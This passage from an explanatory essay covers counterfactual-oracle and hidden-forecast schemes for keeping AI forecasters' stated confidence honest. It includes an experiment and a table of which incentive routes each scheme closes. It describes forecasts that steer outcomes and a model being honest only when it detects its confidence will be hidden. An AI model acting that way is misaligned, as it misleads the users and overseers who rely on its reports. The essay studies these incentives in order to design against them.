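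In one experiment, a small network was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the system hid a forecast, the company earned a fixed amount. When the public saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Training reduced the error to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For a company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden, the trained network publicly forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5.

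A language model could use the same arrangement if the system deleted its stated confidence before the model began to reason, or hid it from the program that decides whether to intervene. The model would then learn how accurate it is when its stated confidence has no influence, which is informative if that influence is normally small. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time without a stated confidence but 66 per cent of the time after reading "70 per cent", its report will be 4 points too high in ordinary use.

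A system that scores only its hidden forecasts may have few to score. If it hides 5 per cent of its forecasts, it makes 20 for each one it can score. It must also let events run their course without anyone seeing the forecast. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful score only if someone tries the treatment without having seen the forecast.

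When a program grades the answers, developers could avoid most of this drawback by hiding the stated confidence throughout training and showing it only to users. But the training questions might then differ from those that users ask. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the original design as choosing training examples at random from actual use. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends making that choice only after the system has responded, so that any case might be a training case. If something in the prompt revealed that the stated confidence would be hidden, a model could learn to be honest only in those cases.

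The scored outcome must also not be influenced by other forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would be predicting the effects of the second's answer. A system that hid a model's low confidence, ran the model again and acted on the new number would make this mistake.

"Nobody reads it" can mean that the system deletes the number, replaces it with a neutral phrase, or keeps it but accepts the answer regardless, and the model's accuracy could differ in each case. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that the safety of such forecasters depends on the exact hypothetical situation and on how several of them interact. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle that plans its answers in an imagined world where they are hidden, so that nobody has to hide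 the real ones, but its reports would still describe a world where nobody reads them.

### Which routes each scheme covers

The table shows how each scheme affects the incentive to exploit each of the three routes of influence, assuming the scheme's conditions hold.

| Scheme | Later reasoning | People and software | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast per response, ordinary score | Not covered | Makes an accurate report possible, but steering can still pay | Not covered |
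| Estimated error alone | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive | Not covered |
| Payment for results | Can increase exaggeration | Rewards steering towards better results | Not covered |
| Random choice with reweighting | Not covered | Removes the incentive | Not covered |
| Competition | Removes the incentive if all share one outcome | Removes the incentive to steer the choice | Not covered |
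| Hidden forecasts | Removes the incentive if the system deletes the number first | Removes the incentive | Not covered |

As with decoupled approval, removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence of the stated confidence. The system prevents that influence only when it deletes or hides the number.

None of these schemes covers training updates, because each one takes the labels as given. If the labels come from the model's own majority vote, a model that is certain of a wrong answer has an estimated error of zero and doesn't lose any competition, and hiding its stated confidence makes no difference. The scores also don't measure how updating the confidence changes the answers.
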